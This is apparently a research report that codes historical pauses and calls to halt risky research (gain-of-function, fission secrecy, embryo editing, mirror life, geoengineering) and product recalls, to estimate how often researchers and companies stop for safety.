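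NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to judge whether it applied. The letters went to at least 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. By comparison, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. Not all 18 projects necessarily stopped. The government expected the figure of 18 to change as officials discussed the details with each laboratory, and exemptions would reduce it further.

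There is no good evidence on whether privately funded laboratories joined the pause. The government's statement did not ask them to register their experiments or to report that they had paused, so their compliance is as hard to check as compliance was in 1974.

The government planned to finish within a year, allowing six months for discussions by the NSABB and the National Research Council and three months to write a policy, but the pause lasted 38 months. NIH lifted it in December 2017 and added an extra stage of review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

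### What a wrong code does to the base rate

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers who did this work faced a decision about stopping at least three times. They paused in January 2012, declined to extend the pause in January 2013, and faced a second pause when the government acted in October 2014. An analyst who codes the 2014 pause as voluntary gets two halts from three opportunities, or 67 percent. One who excludes it because the government took the decision away from the researchers gets one from two, or 50 percent. One who thinks the accidents of 2014 gave the researchers enough reason to stop before the government acted would count it as a refusal and get one from three, or 33 percent.

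The error grows if the analyst counts projects. If each of the 18 letters counts as a voluntary halt, and the analyst adds the two earlier decisions, one of which was a halt, the total is 19 halts from 20 opportunities, or 95 percent. Nearly all of those halts would come from one decision in Washington. These figures rest on too few decisions to be serious estimates, but they show that a single miscoded case can change the answer from "rarely" to "almost always".

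The 2014 pause is good evidence that a funder can stop research it pays for, but it provides little evidence about whether the researchers would have stopped on their own.

### The order of 2025

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. It also directed them to end funding for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China. A policy written in 2024 had been due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

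The 2025 order was broader than the 2014 pause, which was limited to three kinds of virus. The order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and fell under one of seven headings. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread and making it resistant to treatment. Existing grant holders had only been asked to pause in 2014, but in June 2025 NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate or suspend projects that met the definition. This included collaborations that NIH was not funding, according to parts of the notice that the University of Maine reproduced for its staff.

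NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, found at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards in its own review. The group also reports that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, sent the White House a letter listing another 172 awards for possible suspension.

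The order allowed 120 days for the replacement policy, but the government took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) forbids all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review any proposal that might count as such research. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

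The ban still does not cover private research. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of later federal funding. In 2014 the government only asked such laboratories to join the pause.

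Publishing the policy did not restart the suspended projects. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that they would stay paused until it had issued its own instructions and the review body existed. The policy gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries as late as 16 November, still lists the guidance as pending.

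### What the pauses achieved and cost

The 2012 pause achieved its stated aim of giving governments time to review the work, and the 2014 pause ended with an additional check on new proposals. These results don't show that either pause prevented an accident. Such accidents are rare enough that one or three years could easily pass without one even if the research had continued.

Some scientists thought the 2014 pause was unnecessary. One told Scientific American that there was "really no evidence" that the experiments were so risky, and that respected laboratories were doing many of them with careful precautions. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall objected to the wording because viruses mutate all the time, so it is hard to say in advance which deliberate changes might be "reasonably anticipated" to make one more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service listed three possible drawbacks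 of the pause: delayed results, scientists leaving the field for lack of money, and research moving to countries with weaker safeguards. It judged that the actual impact was unclear and probably limited to a narrow field.

The drawbacks of the 2025 suspension are easier to see. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained that NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years, which also halted the development of new drugs and tests. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a measure against pandemics. If about half of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, the order probably stopped much work that most critics of gain-of-function research were not worried about.

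NIH's director argues in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that dangerous gain-of-function research can endanger American lives and that an explicit prohibition is overdue. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter control, has doubts about the policy's drafting. He says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

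The two sides disagree about how likely an accident is and whether safer methods could produce the same knowledge. The government meant to examine both questions during the 2014 pause. The critics have the stronger case on scope, because the researchers in 2012 knew exactly which experiments they were giving up, whereas officials in 2025 had to apply a general definition to thousands of grants.

### Coding the three pauses

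| Question | 2012–13 | 2014–17 | 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A group of scientists | The US government, as funder | The US government, as funder |
| How free was the decision? | Threatened | Ordered for new funding and contracts, threatened for existing grants | Ordered |
| Had harm occurred? | No, only predicted | Accidents in federal laboratories, but harm from the paused work was only predicted | Disputed, because some people blame altered viruses for COVID-19 |
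| What did stopping cost? | About a year of follow-up experiments | New federal money, and work on up to 18 projects at first count | Funding for about 40 projects |
| Could rivals continue? | Yes, anyone who had not signed | Yes, with private or foreign money | Yes, with private or foreign money |
| Was the halt full or partial? | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How long did it last? | About 12 months (60 days planned) | 38 months (12 planned) | About 17 months by mid-November 2026, and continuing |
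| What ended it? | A letter from the researchers, after national reviews | A new review policy | Nothing so far |

Only the 2012 pause can count in the base rate as a voluntary halt by a group. Some halts by existing grant holders in 2014 might also count, as threatened halts, if records showed which grant holders stopped work that their funder had not yet required them to stop.

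## How often have other calls for scientists to stop been followed?

Scientists and campaigners have asked researchers to stop some kind of work in at least eight fields since 1939. Of thirteen such calls, researchers followed six in full, three in part and four not at all. The number followed in full could be as low as one or as high as nine, depending on how strictly the cases are judged, because it is often unclear what a call covered and whether anyone gave anything up.

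### Which calls count

A list of cases of restraint, such as AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, leaves out requests to stop that everybody ignored. A count of how often such requests are followed therefore has to start from a list of requests.

The eight fields are nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, animal-to-human transplants, influenza, human genome editing, gene drives, mirror life and solar geoengineering. A written call in one of these fields counts if it asked identifiable scientists to stop, postpone or withhold a particular kind of work for fear of harm, and if whoever made it had no power to order them to. This rule excludes general warnings and government orders, such as the gain-of-function suspension of 2025. The count also leaves out the 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, because it was addressed to, among others, the companies whose behaviour the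 count is meant to help predict.

Compliance with a call is "full" if nobody who was asked to stop is known to have continued. It is "partial" if some people held back while others continued, or if people met only part of the request. A call fails if the work continued much as before.

The eight fields are the well-known ones, and nobody has systematically searched the journals for others. Forgotten calls probably failed, so the true success rate is likely lower than the count suggests.

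### Fission results, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy entirely alien.

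News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. If fission also released neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and Leo Szilard later recalled that he wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the other group most likely to find the neutrons, but told him only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

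Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers. A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and that number was still unpublished. Szilard and his friends quickly found support for keeping it secret. Two prominent British physicists backed them, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would also wait. They proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and that the journals delay printing them.

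Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. The reason they gave in their cable was a news report that the Washington group had already announced its results. Szilard replied that those results concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot did not change his mind.

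On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Most of the groups Szilard's circle approached had agreed to wait, but one refusal was enough to end the attempt, so its compliance rate would make it look more successful than it was.

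The second attempt worked. In February 1940 Szilard withheld one of his own papers on nuclear reactors. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly and switched to heavy hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

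In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on behalf of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send it their fission papers so it could decide what to withhold. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on fission. The government had declined to act, and in April an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

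Three things had changed since 1939. First, France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Second, Breit spoke for a national body, while Szilard had neither a job nor a home when he first wrote to Joliot. Third, Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date on each paper, though Szilard had gone further by proposing to pay young physicists for the publications they gave up.

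Some papers stayed unpublished for more than five years. In *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, karvind quotes an account of the *Physical Review*'s wartime silence that dates the publication of the paper announcing plutonium's discovery to several months after the bombing of Nagasaki. By then government secrecy had long since replaced the voluntary scheme. The silence was also a clue for Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent Americans had disappeared from the journals.

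However, the physicists withheld only their results. They continued the research, which led to the atomic bomb. This makes 1940 a better precedent for a company that keeps a finished technology private than for one that stops developing it.

### Heritable genome editing

Unlike editing an adult's blood or liver cells, editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, including the cells that pass genes to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They did not object to laboratory research.

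Almost three years later, at the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. He is now free and has returned to gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong 2025). Thousands of people could use the technique, so one defector is a low rate, but the summit's organisers had wanted none.

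In 2019 several leading scientists proposed in *Nature* a global moratorium on pregnancies involving germline editing. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an international agreement not to approve such pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met". Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, strongly backed it, but other scientists opposed it, and governments never made the agreement. No one is publicly known to have started another such pregnancy since, so the scientists who proposed the moratorium achieved part of their aim.

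It is hard to say how much of that restraint is voluntary. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for about ten years Congress has used its spending bills to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos. That effectively makes it illegal to implant an edited embryo in the United States. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses widely used editing tools, is a clearer example of voluntary restraint, because its written licences prohibit using the tools to make heritable changes in humans. Non-profit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, so the prohibition mainly restrains companies.

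In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that together they represent the scientists, companies and patients closest to gene and cell therapy. Most of their members treat patients who have already been born, so they would lose little from the moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their field.

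Companies with a stake in the technology did not wait. That August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025), "We want to be the company that does this in the light." Her company, then called Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies. A second start-up, Preventive, has funding from Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. By November, the three organisations had objected to "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

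Tie's company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, and another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, have since shut down. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, so they shouldn't be counted as compliance. Tie soon launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised in a press release to operate only in the United States and under the oversight of an ethics board. By September 2026 it was testing its technology in cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

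None of these companies is known to have implanted an edited embryo, so they have not broken the moratorium in a narrow sense. But they are raising money to do what it is meant to prevent, which can be read more broadly as rejecting it. They also disagree with the organisations about timing. A biotech founder told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, while the organisations believe understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

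The medical market for embryo editing is small. Undark cites an estimate that in the United States editing might help with fewer than a dozen births a year in which every embryo would otherwise inherit a serious single-gene disorder. In most other cases, parents can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent, would be a larger market, though experts doubt that editing would work for traits shaped by so many genes. The temptation to break a moratorium would therefore grow a great deal if enhancement became practical. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call for a moratorium in August and gave the lack of medical need as one of its three reasons.

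### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It would have few natural predators, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. Some nutrients it needs are scarce in nature, which would limit its growth, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that mirror bacteria might spread anyway, or that someone could engineer them to live on ordinary food.

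*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given at a National Academies workshop, cited a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Nobody organised a halt until December 2024, when 38 scientists (the number given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a long technical report and an article in *Science*. They called for a moratorium and a public discussion of whether the work should ever go ahead.

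Some of the authors had worked towards mirror life before they decided against it. Their change of course is better evidence of willingness to stop than a signature from someone in another field. The authors do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so compliance appears complete after almost two years.

These scientists gave up much less by stopping than they would have if they had been close to success. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that mirror life is not technically feasible now and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. Nobody has a product to sell, though the research might lead to better drugs. Nobody who could build a mirror bacterium within a year has yet had to decide whether to follow the call.

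Researchers continue to work on the components of mirror life, and have made mirror versions of some enzymes, including ones that copy mirrored genetic material. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", and that further progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it, according to BBC Science Focus. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on laws and treaties now because they take so long. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect them.

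Like the biologists of 1974, the mirror-life scientists warned about their own field before anyone had been harmed. But they warned at a much earlier stage of the technology, before anyone had a working method.

### Outdoor geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Campaigners have objected even to small outdoor tests. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to test its equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above Norfolk. Environmental groups asked the government to stop the trial. The researchers postponed it, then cancelled it in 2012, citing a dispute over a patent application and a lack of rules for such experiments.

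The next target was SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment designed to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. It would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind in the stratosphere, according to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). The team planned a flight in Sweden in June 2021 to test only the balloon and its equipment. Indigenous organisations and environmental groups objected, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the public had been properly consulted. The researchers wrote on the Keutsch Group website that they fully supported the recommendation, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight.

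Harvard announced in March 2024 that it had cancelled SCoPEx, which never flew. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the failure to hold field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Frank Keutsch, who led the project, gave a different reason for ending it. He said in a Scientific American article that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". The campaigners got what they asked for, but this is weak evidence that the researchers stopped for safety.

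The halt is also hard to place in the three grades of freedom. It is reasonable to call it "unforced" in the legal sense, because no government ordered it or was clearly about to. But the researchers had lost their launch site and faced years of protest, so they had little chance of carrying on as planned.

Companies went ahead anyway. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits" to pay for more. Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Another start-up, Stardust, has raised tens of millions of dollars to develop reflective particles and hopes governments will become its customers. *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who argued that when responsible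 researchers hold back they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". Harvard's cancellation did not create Make Sunsets, which began earlier, but Wagner is right that the protests stopped only the team that had an advisory committee.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Most of that value would go to the world as a whole, and the scientists who held back could not have collected it, so their restraint is less remarkable than that figure implies. AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to a taboo among climate scientists and doubts that a similar taboo would work in AI, where many people have already built careers.

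### Animal organs and gene drives

In 1998 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on human trials of xenotransplantation, the transplant of animal cells or organs into people, because pig viruses might infect patients and then spread. American regulators allowed trials with extra monitoring, and companies continued testing pig cells. Whole-organ transplants remained rare for another two decades, mainly because patients' immune systems rejected the organs. In 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a man a heart from a genetically modified pig.

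A gene drive is a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring, so that it spreads through a wild population. It could help eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but might be hard to reverse. In 2016, more than 160 campaign groups asked governments at a United Nations meeting for a moratorium on both applied research and releases. The governments declined, and laboratories continued their research. Nobody is known to have released a gene-drive organism into the wild, but developers were not ready to do so in 2016.

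### The tally

| Call | Who was asked | Who complied, and who did not | How long restraint lasted | Product ready to sell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold fission results, 1939 | Physicists outside the dictatorships | Columbia, Washington and leading British physicists agreed. Joliot refused | A few weeks | No, though Joliot hoped for nuclear power | Failure |
| Withhold fission results, 1940 | American journals and physicists | All, as far as is known | Over five years, at first voluntarily | No | Full |
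| Defer some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | No known breach in the West. The Soviet weapons programme never took part | Seven months | No | Full |
| Extend that moratorium, 1975 | Participants at Asilomar | They voted to resume | None | No | Failure |
| Stop animal-to-human transplant trials, 1998 | Doctors, companies and regulators | American companies carried on | None in the United States | No, but trials were under way | Failure |
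| Cancel SPICE, 2011 | A British research team and its funders | The team cancelled | Permanent | No | Full |
| Pause H5N1 transmission research, 2012 | Influenza researchers | The signers, as far as is known | About 12 months | No | Full |
| No pregnancies from edited embryos, 2015 | Scientists worldwide | Nearly all. He Jiankui defected | Three years until the known breach | No | Partial |
| Gene-drive moratorium, 2016 | Governments and researchers | Laboratories carried on, with no known release | None in the laboratory | No | Failure |
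| Global moratorium on such pregnancies, 2019 | Governments and scientists | No known new pregnancy, but governments made no agreement | Over seven years so far | No | Partial |
| Stop SCoPEx, 2021 | Harvard and its Swedish partner | Both | Permanent | No | Full |
| Do not create mirror life, 2024 | Scientists worldwide | All, as far as is known | Almost two years so far | No | Full |
| Ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, 2025 | Scientists, companies and governments | No known pregnancy, but start-ups are preparing | About 18 months so far | No, but companies are developing one | Partial |

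Six of the thirteen calls, or 46 percent, were full successes under this coding. A more generous coding would count a call as a full success if no one is known to have breached its central demand. This would add three calls, because no one is known to have released a gene drive, or to have started a pregnancy with edited embryos since the 2019 call. The rate would then be nine in thirteen, or 69 percent.

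A strict coder would drop the 2012 pause, because the researchers announced it themselves, and the mirror-life call, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. They would also count the 1974 moratorium as partial because of the Soviet programme, and both geoengineering cases as partial because companies later went ahead. That would leave the fission censorship of 1940 as the only full success in eleven cases, or 9 percent. The two coders agree on the facts, so the difference between 9 and 69 percent comes entirely from coding decisions.

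The thirteen cases are also not all independent. Three concern the same technique in human embryos, and Szilard and his friends were behind both attempts to keep fission research secret. With so few fields, adding one overlooked call, whether followed or not, would change the rate by several percentage points.

The column on products depends less on judgement. No one who was asked to stop had a product ready to sell. Companies that were preparing one, as with pig cells in 1998 and embryo editing in 2025, carried on. Scientists who stopped usually gave up a publication, a grant or a few months, so their record is weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing sales.

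## How often do makers of drugs, cars and consumer goods stop for safety?

Companies that make cars, drugs and household goods often stop for safety, even though they lose sales when they do. They announced more than 1,700 recalls in the United States in 2025. Nobody counts the defects that companies knew about and did not act on, so that total does not show how often companies stop when they have reason to. The few figures that approximate this rate range from about 30 to 80 percent, and all of them are for products that a regulator had already flagged.

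### Why "voluntary" says little

The Food and Drug Administration cannot order the recall of most human drugs, but it can ask a court to seize a defective drug or forbid its sale. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010), companies typically recall a faulty batch themselves to avoid "a potentially more significant enforcement action". The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.7.40 Recall policy*, describes a recall as both voluntary and an alternative to a court case. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and of controlled substances such as opioids, and its recall procedures include instructions for mandatory recalls of food and tobacco. A bill that reached the House in March 2026, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, would extend its power to order recalls of controlled substances to all drugs.

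Car makers that decide a vehicle has a safety defect must by law tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, within five business days, according to NHTSA's *Recalls Data*. They must then notify owners. Their real choice is whether to classify a problem as a safety defect. If they don't, NHTSA can investigate and, if its engineers disagree, mandate a recall.

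The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers most household goods, usually negotiates recalls with companies. Once a company agrees to a recall, selling the recalled product is illegal, according to CPSC (2026). The halt is therefore voluntary only at the start. A company that refuses a recall may face a public warning or a penalty. In 2025 the CPSC and the Justice Department secured the first criminal sentences of executives under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

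Most recalls therefore belong under "threatened". The Tylenol recall of 1982 was unusual because the FDA had advised against it the day before.

### The official counts

NHTSA separates the recalls that its own investigations influenced from those that they did not. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives these figures for vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment:

| | Recalls, 2025 | Items affected, 2025 | Recalls, 2005–2025 | Items affected, 2005–2025 |
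|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not influenced | 874 | 15.5 million | 14,630 | 409 million |
| Influenced | 123 | 15.8 million | 2,301 | 324 million |
| All | 997 | 31.3 million | 16,931 | 732 million |

NHTSA influenced only 12 percent of recalls in 2025, but those recalls covered half of the affected items. Over the whole period, the recalls it influenced covered about 141,000 items on average, and the others about 28,000. Companies may be readier to act without pressure when a recall is small and cheap. NHTSA may also direct its limited staff towards defects in popular models, which produce more complaints. Both explanations are probably true, but we can't tell from these counts how much each contributes.

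The influenced share also ranged from 37 percent of recalls in 2008 to 3 percent in 2022. The regulator may have investigated less, so the lower share doesn't show that car makers became far more conscientious. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) reports that NHTSA opened 65 investigations in 2015, 28 in 2016 and 12 in 2020.

A car recall is usually a repair campaign, and the maker can often keep building the model during the recall. For 79 percent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, a final remedy was available within two months. Some recalls need only a software update that the maker sends to the car. Many owners never respond, and the average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 was 73 percent. Treating each recall as equivalent to abandoning a product would greatly overstate how willing companies are to stop.

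By a rough measure, makers of household goods agreed to 78 percent of the recalls that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission sought in 2025. *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026) counts 422 recalls that year, and calculates that there would have been 541 if every company named in the agency's public safety warnings had cooperated. However, 208 of the 422 recalls were for products that broke a federal rule, and those products had caused only two minor injuries and no deaths. These companies were mostly complying with the law, which is a much easier decision than withdrawing a legal product because of a suspected danger.

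The FDA recorded 317 drug recall events in fiscal year 2025, according to RAPS (2025). Most were in Class II, the middle of three grades of danger. In the same year, the agency received 4,059 initial reports of quality problems under a rule that gives companies three working days to report them, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. That is about thirteen reports for each recall, but one recall can settle several reports and many of the problems were minor, so the ratio doesn't show that companies ignored the other reports. Packaging faults made up 35 percent of the reported problems.

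### The defects that lead to no recall

Damavandi and Astvansh come closer to a proper denominator because they collected NHTSA's investigations whether or not a recall followed. Of the 577 investigations the agency closed between January 2009 and May 2021, 309 (54 percent) led to at least one recall.

Not all of those 268 were refusals, since investigators probably found no defect in some cases, and some investigations only check whether an earlier recall worked. Among real defects that NHTSA examined, the share that ended in a recall was therefore likely higher than 54 percent. But the figure leaves out defects that NHTSA never examined, and companies are in a much better position to know about those. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received 44 complaints on average, while the manufacturer had received 222.

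Even the recalls that followed investigations came, on average, 579 days after the car maker became aware of the defect. The awareness dates come from the makers' own filings, which *The Recall Decision Exposed* compiled for 2,120 recalls by 27 car makers. Companies have some room to choose the date they report, so the true delay may be longer.

Recall counts can miss cases where a company stopped selling a product, as well as cases where it refused to stop. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* cites Essure, a sterilisation device that Bayer took off the market without a formal recall. It also mentions laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools that can spread cancerous cells inside the abdomen. The FDA published guidance about them, but no formal recall followed.

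### How long harmful drugs stay on sale

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the most comprehensive study of drug withdrawals. The researchers searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks for prescription drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of suspected harm. They excluded contaminated products and 75 that companies had withdrawn for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462 drugs, they looked for the first published report of the harmful reaction and the year the drug was first withdrawn in any country.

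The median delay between the first report of a harmful reaction and the drug's withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was fifteen years or more. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but the delay did not consistently shorten over time. Doctors began to report harmful reactions sooner after a drug's launch, but this did not lead to faster withdrawals.

Only 43 of the 462 drugs (9 percent) left the market worldwide, and another 179 did so in a single country. Africa had the fewest withdrawals per country, which Onakpoya and colleagues link to weaker regulation and monitoring. Companies acting mainly on their own view of the danger would probably have stopped selling a drug everywhere at about the same time. The pattern suggests that national regulators decided many of these cases, though the study does not separate their decisions from the companies'.

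Much of the six-year delay may have been the time it took for the evidence to become credible, rather than negligence. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence before withdrawal was a set of case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. A single case report often describes a coincidence, and a company could not stay in business if it withdrew a drug after every one.

The study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it cannot show how many dangerous drugs stayed on sale. Lasser and colleagues (2002) started from approvals instead. Of 548 new drugs that reached the American market between 1975 and 1999, 56 received a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons. Sixteen left the market, so if each of the 56 counts as an opportunity to halt, the rate of full halts is 29 percent. That is a better estimate than any count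 of withdrawals alone, but a warning is often the right response, because a cancer drug that damages the heart may still prevent more deaths than it causes.

### What speeds up or delays a recall

Several studies have examined the timing of recalls. They are informative about motives, since a company that delays has usually already noticed the problem.

Companies seem to prefer not to be the first to announce a recall. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years and found that 73 percent came in clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days, and 7.6 more recalls followed the first. The first company's share price fell too, and its fall was up to 67 percent larger than those of the companies that followed. Some clusters might arise because several makers used the same faulty part, but that would not obviously explain why the first company's share price falls more.

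The makeup of a company's board also makes a difference. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, by Kaitlin Wowak and three colleagues, covers 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 companies from 2002 to 2013. Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. That is a 35 percent reduction, which implies that all-male boards took about 80 days. Companies also recalled more products with minor defects as they added women to their boards. The researchers tried to rule out that more careful companies simply appoint more women, though a study of this kind cannot exclude it completely.

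How quickly a company recalls a product also depends on who is to blame. Toy companies took much longer than retailers to announce recalls, according to a summary of research in strategy+business. A retailer can blame the manufacturer, and a toy company can blame a contractor for lead paint, but a design flaw is the toy company's own fault. A later study of 833 toy recalls by 445 firms between 1988 and 2018 also found that the delay depended on whether the flaw was in design or manufacturing, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*.

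*Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that cares only about profit. Such a company will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, presumably because most of its sales are still to come, or when publicity would do more damage to its sales. Data from the car industry supported the model. The result about early discovery is discouraging because an early recall would prevent the most harm.

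### Stopping before a product goes on sale

Drug companies abandon most of their projects before the drug reaches the market, and safety is a common reason. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook et al., 2014) reviewed 142 of the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. Safety was the main reason for 82 percent of closures before human trials and 62 percent in Phase I, when a drug is first given to a small number of people. In later trials, projects usually closed because the drug did not work well enough.

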